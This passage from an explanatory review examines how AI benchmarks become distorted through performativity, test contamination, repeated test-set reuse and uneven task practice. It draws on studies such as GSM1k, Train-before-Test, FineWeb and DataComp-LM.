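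The ranking counted students' admission test scores, so schools moved money into scholarships for high-scoring applicants. It also included a reputation survey, so schools spent money on brochures for the academics and lawyers who might fill it in. Some schools put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, where their scores didn't count. Espeland and Sauder also described a self-fulfilling effect. A school could slip a few places because of a trivial difference in the numbers, lose good applicants, and end up weaker.

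Reactivity and Goodhart's law overlap, but neither includes the other. A law school that hired better teachers to climb the ranking would be reacting to it, yet the ranking might remain just as accurate. Conversely, a team that picks the luckiest of ten models gets an inflated score without changing how it builds them. Law schools also could not opt out of being ranked by the magazine, whereas AI developers choose which scores to announce, so the pressure from any single benchmark is probably weaker.

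The law school that fell in the ranking and then became weaker is an example of performativity, in which a prediction or measure changes the thing it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, gives the example of medicine, where doctors want to predict an illness early so that they can prevent it.

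Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a predictive model as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $Z$ is a single case, made up of features $X$, such as an applicant's income, and an outcome $Y$, such as whether the applicant defaults. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on that case, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all cases. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises once people act on the model's predictions. In the ordinary expected error, the distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$. That is reasonable for MNIST, because a digit classifier doesn't affect how people write digits, but not for a bank whose choice of model changes who defaults.

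Perdomo and colleagues work through an example with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For half the tosses, the forecaster announces a chance of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta$, and the actual chance is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. (The other half mirror these, with tails favoured.) Here $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have anyway, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's influence.

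With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right forecast would be 70% if forecasts had no influence. But once the forecaster announces 70%, the actual chance becomes 72%. If the forecaster then announces 72%, it becomes 72.2%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the actual chance agree at about 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Yet the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%. It exaggerates the actual chance, which is then only 72.5%, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy thus has a reason to make outcomes more predictable.

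Their framework is about predictive models, so it applies to benchmarks only by analogy. The benchmark's tasks and scoring rule correspond to $\theta$, and the AI systems that developers build in response correspond to $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to funders, who give money to high scorers and so make high scores even more valuable. A company that tops a programming benchmark by luck might use the new money to hire better engineers and then build the best programming model. The ranking would have become more accurate because people believed it, whereas Goodhart's law predicts that it would become less accurate.

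The analogy fails because a benchmark's effect depends on when it is published. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever anyone deploys it, but a benchmark published in 2021 would have tested very different systems if its makers had waited until 2026. Their proof that repeated retraining stabilizes depends on this assumption, and on small changes in the model having limited effects on the world, so it doesn't show that the cycle of new benchmarks and new models will stabilize.

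### Dividing effort between measured and unmeasured work

A benchmark can do harm even when its scores are accurate and nobody games them. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the underlying problem in jobs that involve several kinds of work, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was paying teachers based on their pupils' test results. Strong rewards for the measured work draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed salary.

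A similar simple model shows how this could affect an AI developer. The developer has 100 units of effort and spends $m$ of them on abilities that a benchmark measures and $u$ on qualities it doesn't measure, such as admitting uncertainty. The benchmark score is $\sqrt{m}$, and the value to users is $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of either kind of effort adds less than the one before.

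If the market rewards the score alone, the developer sets $m = 100$. If it rewards score and value equally, the developer maximises their sum, $2\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}$. The sum is largest when shifting effort either way would not increase it, which happens when $m = 4u$, so $m = 80$ and $u = 20$.

| What the market rewards | Measured effort $m$ | Unmeasured effort $u$ | Score | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
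| Value alone | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Score and value equally | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Score, with value at a quarter of its weight | 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Score alone | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Rewarding the score alone raises the score by 41% and lowers the value to users by 29%, compared with an even split. This is the kind of harm El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong, although nobody in the model cheats. Keeping the test questions secret would make no difference, because the score already measures exactly the work it covers.

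Modest pressure from users limits the damage. When value counts as much as the score, users get 95% of the best possible result. When it counts only a quarter as much, their pressure still recovers more than two-fifths of the loss, because the first few units of neglected work are so productive. Moving four units of effort from measured to neglected work lowers the score by about 0.2 and adds about 2 from the neglected work.

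This result depends heavily on the square roots. If every unit of measured work added one point to both score and value, and every unit of unmeasured work added two points to value, the developer would do only measured work until value counted as much as the score. Any weaker pressure from users would have no effect.

The model also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for a fixed amount of effort and don't help each other. If training on mathematics also made an AI system better at planning a project, users would lose less from a focus on the benchmark than the table shows. Another assumption is that all measured work is useful. A developer who spent some of those 80 units on tricks that raised only the score would leave users worse off than the table shows.

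Finally, users have to recognise unmeasured quality and reward it soon enough to affect the developer's plans. A programmer may notice within a week that an assistant writes code that is hard to maintain, but a patient may never find out that a medical chatbot sounded more certain than it should have. Users who can't judge quality may choose a model by its benchmark score, which adds to the pressure on developers to raise that score.

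## Leaked answers, reused tests and practice on the test's task

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gives one of them as an example: James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. Suppose this problem is in the test set and a developer's model gets it wrong. The benchmark could lead the next version to get it right in three ways.

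Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. For example, someone posts James's problem and its solution on a homework site, and the developer's web crawl picks up the page. The model learns that "624" follows those words, but it might still fail if the problem were changed to give James three friends.

Test-set reuse means scoring repeatedly on the same test set and using the results to make later choices. For example, the developer trains 100 versions with slightly different settings and keeps the one with the highest GSM8K score. Its score is probably partly due to luck, and James's problem may be one of several it happened to get right.

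Training on the test task means training on data similar to the test items, but not on the items themselves. The developer collects half a million other word problems about eggs, wages and train tickets. From these, the model learns to turn "twice a week" into 104 times a year and to put its final number where the scoring program reads it. The invented invoice company from the opening section did this with two-page tables.

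Only contamination exposes the model to the answers. When a test is reused, no model trains on its questions, but the developer can infer a little about the answers from the total scores. If a new version of the model gains a point, at least one of its changed answers must be right. Developers can train a model on the test's task without using the test questions or the scores.

Replacing every problem in a test with a new one of the same kind should remove most of the gain from leaked answers or from choosing model versions that happened to score well. But a model that has practised word problems should keep most of its gain, so fresh questions are a poor way to find out how much it has practised.

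### How researchers look for leaked answers

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a 2026 audit, lists four common routes for a leak. A crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or it may pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. A collection of instructions for fine-tuning may include similar questions and answers. A developer may also add the test items on purpose.

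With access to the training data, researchers can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, point out two weaknesses of the method: outsiders rarely have the data, and a paraphrased question escapes the search. Other methods work on the model itself:

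- Benchmark makers can plant a unique string of characters in their files. A model that later reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on them. But a copy of a question on somebody's blog won't include the string.
- Researchers can check how probable the model finds the test's exact wording. A suspiciously high probability suggests that it has seen the text, although plain, predictable sentences also get high probabilities.
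- In a multiple-choice test, researchers can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject helps with the right answer but much less with the exact wording of a wrong one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites work in which some commercial models could do this.
- Researchers can compare a model's score on the published questions with its score on paraphrases or on newly written questions.

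*Why machines will still not rule the world* summarises a review of 55 studies that concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across kinds of leak, stages of training and levels of access to the model. Developers can also deliberately evade detection, according to work that Xiao and Cheng cite, and later reinforcement learning can conceal a leak.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

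Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. This check removed about a third of the 2,108 drafts.

A lower score on the new problems means little if they are harder, so the team put much of its effort into matching the difficulty of the two tests. It matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, since models struggle with large numbers. It also showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and rewarded them for identifying the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group had 15 minutes to solve problems and solved an average of 4.07 old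 ones and 4.36 new ones. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

Some newer models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k. Scores dropped for almost every size of Phi and Mistral model, but dropped little or not at all for the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

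Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' good results. Their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be strong enough that leaked answers make no difference. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. If they are right, GSM1k can't detect leaks in strong models, because remembering an answer doesn't help a model that can already work it out.

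To find out whether leaks caused the drops, the team calculated the log-probability that each model assigned to the GSM8K test set, the same quantity that pretraining maximises for the training text, and divided it by the number of characters. Models that found the test text more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract presents 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would make the relationship stronger, but the other statistics in the paper fit the weaker reading better.)

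That is modest support for contamination, and some models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a very high probability and had almost no drop, even though their developers had reported a few GSM8K items in the published training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore think leaks are probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that developers may also have trained on data similar to the test (task practice) or picked final versions by their benchmark scores (test-set reuse).

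*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that GSM1k may be harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody matched between the two tests, or that models may have adapted to GSM8K's writing style. Greater difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the results, because several Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Adaptation to style is harder to rule out. If it occurred, some of the gain from practising on similar problems would be specific to GSM8K's style and would not carry over to a fresh test.

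### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a 2026 study of much newer models, makes a similar comparison for programming. It uses 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and modified versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench, with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks.

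These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study but harder to interpret. Changing a task's requirements can make it more difficult, which could explain why two models lost similar amounts. The study's more convincing evidence is in what the models write.

For this part the researchers tested four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. They showed each model a few solved examples and then a test question. They let the model keep writing after its answer, where the software would normally stop it, and it produced more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers compared this text with the rest of the test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the question, its answer and any options all matched word for word, ignoring capitals and spacing.

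Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions. In one case it continued through the test set in order and included the original's typo "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 34.6% of the main version of GPQA.

| Base model | HumanEval items recited | GSM8K items recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
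|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

A model is unlikely to produce these long exact matches unless it trained on the test. But the method can give false alarms when test items resemble one another. WinoGrande, for example, pairs sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that has seen one can often write the other. Each of the four models "recited" 12% to 15% of it, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* sensibly doesn't treat those matches as leaks.

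The last column of the table assumes that a model could not have solved any recited problem by itself. This assumption moves ERNIE-5.5-Flash from first place to last and cuts its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. A model that could solve every GSM8K problem by itself would suffer a similar cut if it had also memorised 80% of them. The study therefore proves that the leak happened but doesn't show how many points it added. The other models' adjusted scores could also be too high if the researchers failed to detect some leaks.

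Models that have been through the later stages of training also show signs of leaks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model tasks to do on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task never mentions them. The model might have guessed suitable ranges from general knowledge of choral music, so this example alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the study set out to replicate, also found that K3.1 kept applying such a rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which a good guess wouldn't explain.

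### Whether leaks change the rankings

Leaks would not change the rankings if they raised every model's score equally. Xiao and Cheng tested this on 47 public models from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, using results other researchers released in 2024. They ranked the models on the original questions of four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and again on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

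The method can detect leaks. The same data included models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On average, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrase, after a correction for a clean model's scores on both. One model trained at a higher learning rate fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when the questions changed. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but Xiao and Cheng could catch those with a further set of newly written questions. The public models' ranking on that set had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking.

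The paper's title also claims that contamination inflates scores, but stable rankings can't establish that. A correlation across 47 models of very different sizes is weak evidence about how two close rivals compare, since three places in the ranking could decide the winner.

The results for ERNIE-5.5-Flash suggest that the older models may be a poor guide to newer ones. One model recites 80% of GSM8K and another less than 1%, so the leak affects models very unequally. Xiao and Cheng estimate that it would take a gap of about 16 points between contaminated and clean models to reorder a leaderboard substantially. They found one gap of that size among the 47 public models, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

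### How repeated scoring inflates a result

Hardt and Recht give the textbook advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Almost nobody in machine learning follows it. The damage from reusing the test set depends on how many times developers look at the scores and what they do with them.

A developer might test 100 variants of a model, each of which would get 50% of questions right in the long run, and keep the one with the highest score. On a test with $n$ questions, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions and 0.5 for 10,000. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high. The developer therefore gains about 5.6 points on the small test and 1.3 on the large one without improving the model.

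Trying more variants adds surprisingly little. The chance that a score is more than $t$ standard errors too high falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $k$ variants, the luckiest will be near the point where $k\,e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, or $t = \sqrt{2\log k}$. The error of the best score therefore grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}.$$

This holds when the developer fixes all the variants in advance. A developer who uses earlier scores to design the next model can do much more damage, as an extreme case with yes-or-no questions shows. Somebody who knows nothing about the subject fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits each one for scoring. About half score slightly above 50%. The others score slightly below, so reversing all their answers puts them slightly above as well. Each sheet now scores better than chance, by an average of about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on a test with $n$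 questions.

The cheat then makes a final sheet by taking a majority vote of the 100 on every question. The sheets' small advantages add up in proportion to $k$, while their random errors partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{k}$. The combined advantage is therefore about $\sqrt{k}$ times that of a single sheet, so the error grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

until the score approaches 100%. The table gives the average gain over a true accuracy of 50%, in percentage points.

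| What the developer does | Gain on 500 questions | Gain on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best of 100 sheets | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Keeps the best of 10,000 sheets | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Combines 100 sheets by vote | 14 | 3.2 |
| Combines 10,000 sheets by vote | 50 | 29 |

With 10,000 scores to work from, the coin-tosser gets almost every question right on the smaller test without reading any of them, but this is no help on new questions.

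*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a defence for competition organisers, who had mostly relied on rounding scores or limiting how often a team could submit. Its algorithm shows a team a new score only when that score clearly beats the team's previous best. Someone who submitted answers chosen by coin toss would learn almost nothing, because hardly any of their submissions would qualify. The guaranteed upper limit on the leaderboard's error shrinks as $1/n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the size of the test. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved this to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomised version of the algorithm.

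Unlike the coin-tosser, developers normally change a model because they expect the change to help, and most new variants answer most questions as the old ones did. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments with image classifiers, that this similarity makes a test set last longer. Two variants' scores can differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With independent errors and 50% accuracy, those questions make up half the test. If they make up only a tenth for every pair of variants, the typical difference due to luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.1/0.5}$, or about 0.45. The best of 100 variants then gains 2.5 points from luck on 500 questions instead of 5.6, and 0.6 on 10,000 instead of 1.3.

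Overfitting a test of fixed size can also get harder as models improve and become more alike. For example, two models that each get 95% of the questions right can disagree on at most a tenth of them.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that this reuse had greatly inflated the published accuracies. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new photographs collected in the same way as the originals.

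Accuracy fell, but the models stayed in much the same order. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls their ranking on the new data "remarkably consistent" with the old one and says the result deeply surprised its authors. If reuse had produced most of the apparent progress, the models that researchers had tuned most heavily to the old photographs should have lost the most accuracy and dropped in the ranking. The general fall fits better with the new photographs being slightly harder for every model, although the comparison can't completely separate the two causes.

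Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the organisers use a hidden part to decide the winner. Both parts usually come from the same source, so a large drop in scores on the hidden part would point to reuse as the cause. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of a substantial drop, according to the summary in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). Scores on the visible part were also a good predictor of teams' rankings on the hidden part, even though thousands of teams could enter the same competition.

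*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a related problem in automatic searches for a model's best settings. Such a search can go too far and choose settings that look better on the data used for the search but do worse on separate test data. This happened in about 40% of searches. In the rest, using the same data many times did not make the final choice worse.

These results make reuse a less likely explanation for inflated scores than theory alone would suggest, but they come from conditions that favour a stable test. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the usual test set in machine learning at 10,000 items or more, whereas AIME has 30 problems a year. If 100 independent variants each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score on 30 questions would be about 23 percentage points higher by chance. The same kind of selection occurs if a company tries several undisclosed variants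 on a leaderboard based on users' votes and publishes only the best result.

### How practice on the task changes comparisons

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating. People want models that can answer questions, so a developer who has only trained a model to continue web pages has good reason to add some questions and answers to the training data. But developers do this to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare.

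From late 2023, more developers reported such practices. The makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Others chose their pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. They scored all of them on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted the equation

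$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the amount of computation used to pretrain it. Accuracy stays at $r$, the level of random guessing, until $\log C$ passes a threshold $c_e$, and then rises at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The number of interest is $\theta$, the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining computation.

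Newer models were ahead by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, had improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already had much of this practice.

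A model's age is only a rough measure of how much practice it has had, since newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. So the researchers also gave older models practice on the task and compared their scores with those of the same models before the practice. The practised versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the actual gap between older and newer models. When both versions then received further practice, the difference disappeared again.

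Another experiment helps to separate practice from leaked answers. It used ARC Challenge, which contains school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. The usual version of both tests doesn't give the model a list of options. Instead, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones. The researchers then presented the same questions in MMLU's format, where the model picks from four listed options, and newer models had a large advantage. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both versions, so the result better fits familiarity with the multiple-choice format, which would help only in the second.

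How much this diminishes the newer models' achievement depends on the benchmark. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so a gain that comes from handling lettered options better is an artefact of the test. GSM8K is supposed to measure arithmetic reasoning, and a model that has practised on 600,000 problems may well be better at it, so a school that wanted a homework assistant would have good reason to prefer that model. For GSM8K, the results undermine the narrower claim that newer models were better because their developers had found more efficient ways to pretrain them.

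The same confusion affects claims about "emergent" abilities, which seem absent from small models and appear suddenly in large ones. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models more practice on the task, the jumps faded. Small models did better than guessing, and accuracy increased more steadily with computation. At least some of the apparent jump on MMLU may therefore occur because only models above a certain size can handle the exam without practice.

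### Giving every model the same practice

If uneven practice distorts comparisons, one remedy is to give every model the same practice. Guanhua Zhang and two colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first released in 2025). They took 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training data before scoring it on that benchmark's test set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

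They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models on average. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

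The low initial agreement between benchmarks is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its scores. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a $\tau$ of only 0.55 with each other before equal preparation raised it to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) got a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data, so it could help with benchmarks that don't supply any.

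Agreement among the benchmarks doesn't prove that the new ranking is right for every purpose. After equal fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, so the 24 benchmarks were mostly measuring the same thing. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues call this factor "model potential", or how well a model can do after preparation for a task. Their choice of benchmarks may have increased the agreement slightly, because they left out six where fine-tuning had odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

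The method also requires permission to fine-tune a model, which companies don't always give, and it becomes expensive for the largest models. It suits a hospital that is choosing a model to train on its own records. A hospital that will use the model as sold needs the ordinary score, because that score reflects whatever practice the developer included in training.

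## How benchmarks guide the choice of training data and reinforcement-learning tasks

Giving every model the same practice helps people compare finished models, but developers still choose what to train their models on, often using benchmark scores as a guide. Benchmarks start to influence these choices in pretraining, when developers decide which parts of the web to keep.

Developers have to select their training data, because a web crawl mixes encyclopaedia articles with advertisements, duplicates and lists of keywords. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), they filter their sources, change the proportions of each and reorder the text. They want to keep the "high-quality" pages, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, points out that nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news article by quality without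 a task in mind. In practice, researchers select text, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and adjust the selection, so the benchmarks become that task, often without anyone having decided that they should.

### Choosing a mixture with small models

The most reliable way to compare two mixtures of text would be to train a full-sized model on each. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, rules this out as too expensive, so developers use small stand-ins called proxy models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a typical procedure, from a method called RegMix:

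1. The developer divides the text into $K$ sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and draws up rival mixtures. Each mixture is a list of shares $x_1, \dots, x_K$ that add up to 1.
2. The developer trains a small model on each mixture and scores all of them in the same way.
3. From these results, the developer fits a formula that predicts the score from the shares.
4. The formula predicts scores for a large number of untried mixtures, and the developer trains a larger model on the one with the best prediction.

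*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes a recent case. Its developers trained about five small models for every source of text, so 20 sources would take 100 models. Each had 30 million parameters. Models that small often do no better than guessing on a hard question, so the team didn't count right answers. It measured how probable each model found the correct answer, in bits per byte:

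$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\log_2 P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here the $x_t$ are the tokens of the correct answer and $B$ is its length in bytes. If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the result is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If another mixture raises the probability to 1/4, the result improves to 0.5, even though both models might still choose a wrong answer. The team fitted a separate formula for each task and looked for the mixture with the lowest predicted average.

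The choice of tests determines how much each ability counts toward that average. A suite with three science tests and one on stories gives science three times the weight of stories, and an ability that no test covers has no weight. A source of text that helps only with an untested ability will seem not worth including in the training data.

The method also depends on the same mixtures working best for small and large models. *Olmix* (2026) compared models of 30 million and 1 billion parameters trained on the same mixtures and found a rank correlation of about 0.9. But *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small proxy models tend to be inaccurate for mathematics and code, because they haven't trained for long enough to show much ability at either. Small experiments are therefore most reliable for the easier tests.

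### How FineWeb's makers filtered the web

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, built FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report training more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters to decide how to clean the text. Within each experiment, the models differed only in their data. The team trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data, then compared the versions by their average scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC.

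The team chose these eight benchmarks because their scores varied little between runs, rose fairly steadily during training and were above chance even for small models. These are sensible criteria for measurement, but they don't include whether anyone needs a model that can do the tasks.

The benchmark scores helped the team find a mistake in how it removed duplicate pages. The team had assumed that it should remove them across all 96 snapshots at once, but the resulting model scored barely better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In one of the oldest snapshots, the team then found that a model trained on the 10% of text it had kept scored worse than one trained on the 90% it had removed. The researchers read samples and found more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists in the text they had kept. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, and the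 scores rose.

Models trained on an older dataset, C4, still scored higher on one benchmark, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, so the team tried C4's cleaning rules and adopted almost all of them. One rule drops any page that contains a curly bracket, which is common in program code but rare in prose. It removed 2.8% of the tokens and gave a small boost on HellaSwag. None of the eight benchmarks tests programming, so these experiments couldn't have shown whether the rule made models worse at it.

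The team then devised 16 new filters, tested them by training models on the filtered text, and kept the three that raised the average score most. These filters remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, much of the text repeats, or most lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they cut about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. A page of song lyrics could easily fail all three tests.

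To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset, the researchers had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with school-level knowledge as the standard. They trained a classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it over all of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored at least 3 because that cut-off gave the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag. This removed more than 90% of the text. Training a model on the remaining text instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC.

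The classifier favoured pages about education, history and culture and reduced the share of pages about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. That is a reasonable trade for a model that will answer school questions. The model might be worse at helping someone with a tenancy agreement, but none of the eight benchmarks tests this. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

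### DataComp-LM, a benchmark for training data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the search for good training data into a competition. Participants all start from the same pool of web text, which has 240 trillion tokens in full, and train models with the same code and settings, so only their selection of text differs. The models are scored on 53 tests, with most attention on MMLU and on a "Core" average of 22 tests that give a steady signal even for small models.

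The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. Across ten ways of selecting data, they found a correlation of 0.84 between the results of models with about 400 million parameters and those of models with 7 billion. The smaller run takes 26 hours on one high-end graphics processor and the larger one takes 3,700 hours, so a team can try more than a hundred ideas in the computing time of one full test.

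The best filter was a simple classifier that compares each page with a set of examples of good text and keeps the top 10%. The Core score depended heavily on the choice of examples. It was 35.7 with Wikipedia and 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages similar to the one used for GPT-3. The highest score, 41.0, came from combining a collection of instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, so it isn't surprising that selecting text that answers questions raised the score, and doing so loosely resembles training on the test task.

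Choosing training text by people's own ideas of quality worked less well. Li and colleagues found that human judgments were of little use in identifying good training text, and adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to the winning dataset lowered its Core score by 1.2 points. Leaked answers don't seem to explain the dataset's success. When the organisers deleted the MMLU and HellaSwag questions and answer options they had found in its pages, scores on those two tests didn't fall.

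A model trained mainly on this data scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the computation. But models trained on the dataset were weaker at programming and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attributed to their focus on language understanding in the first version of the competition. They added separate collections of code and mathematics for their largest model.

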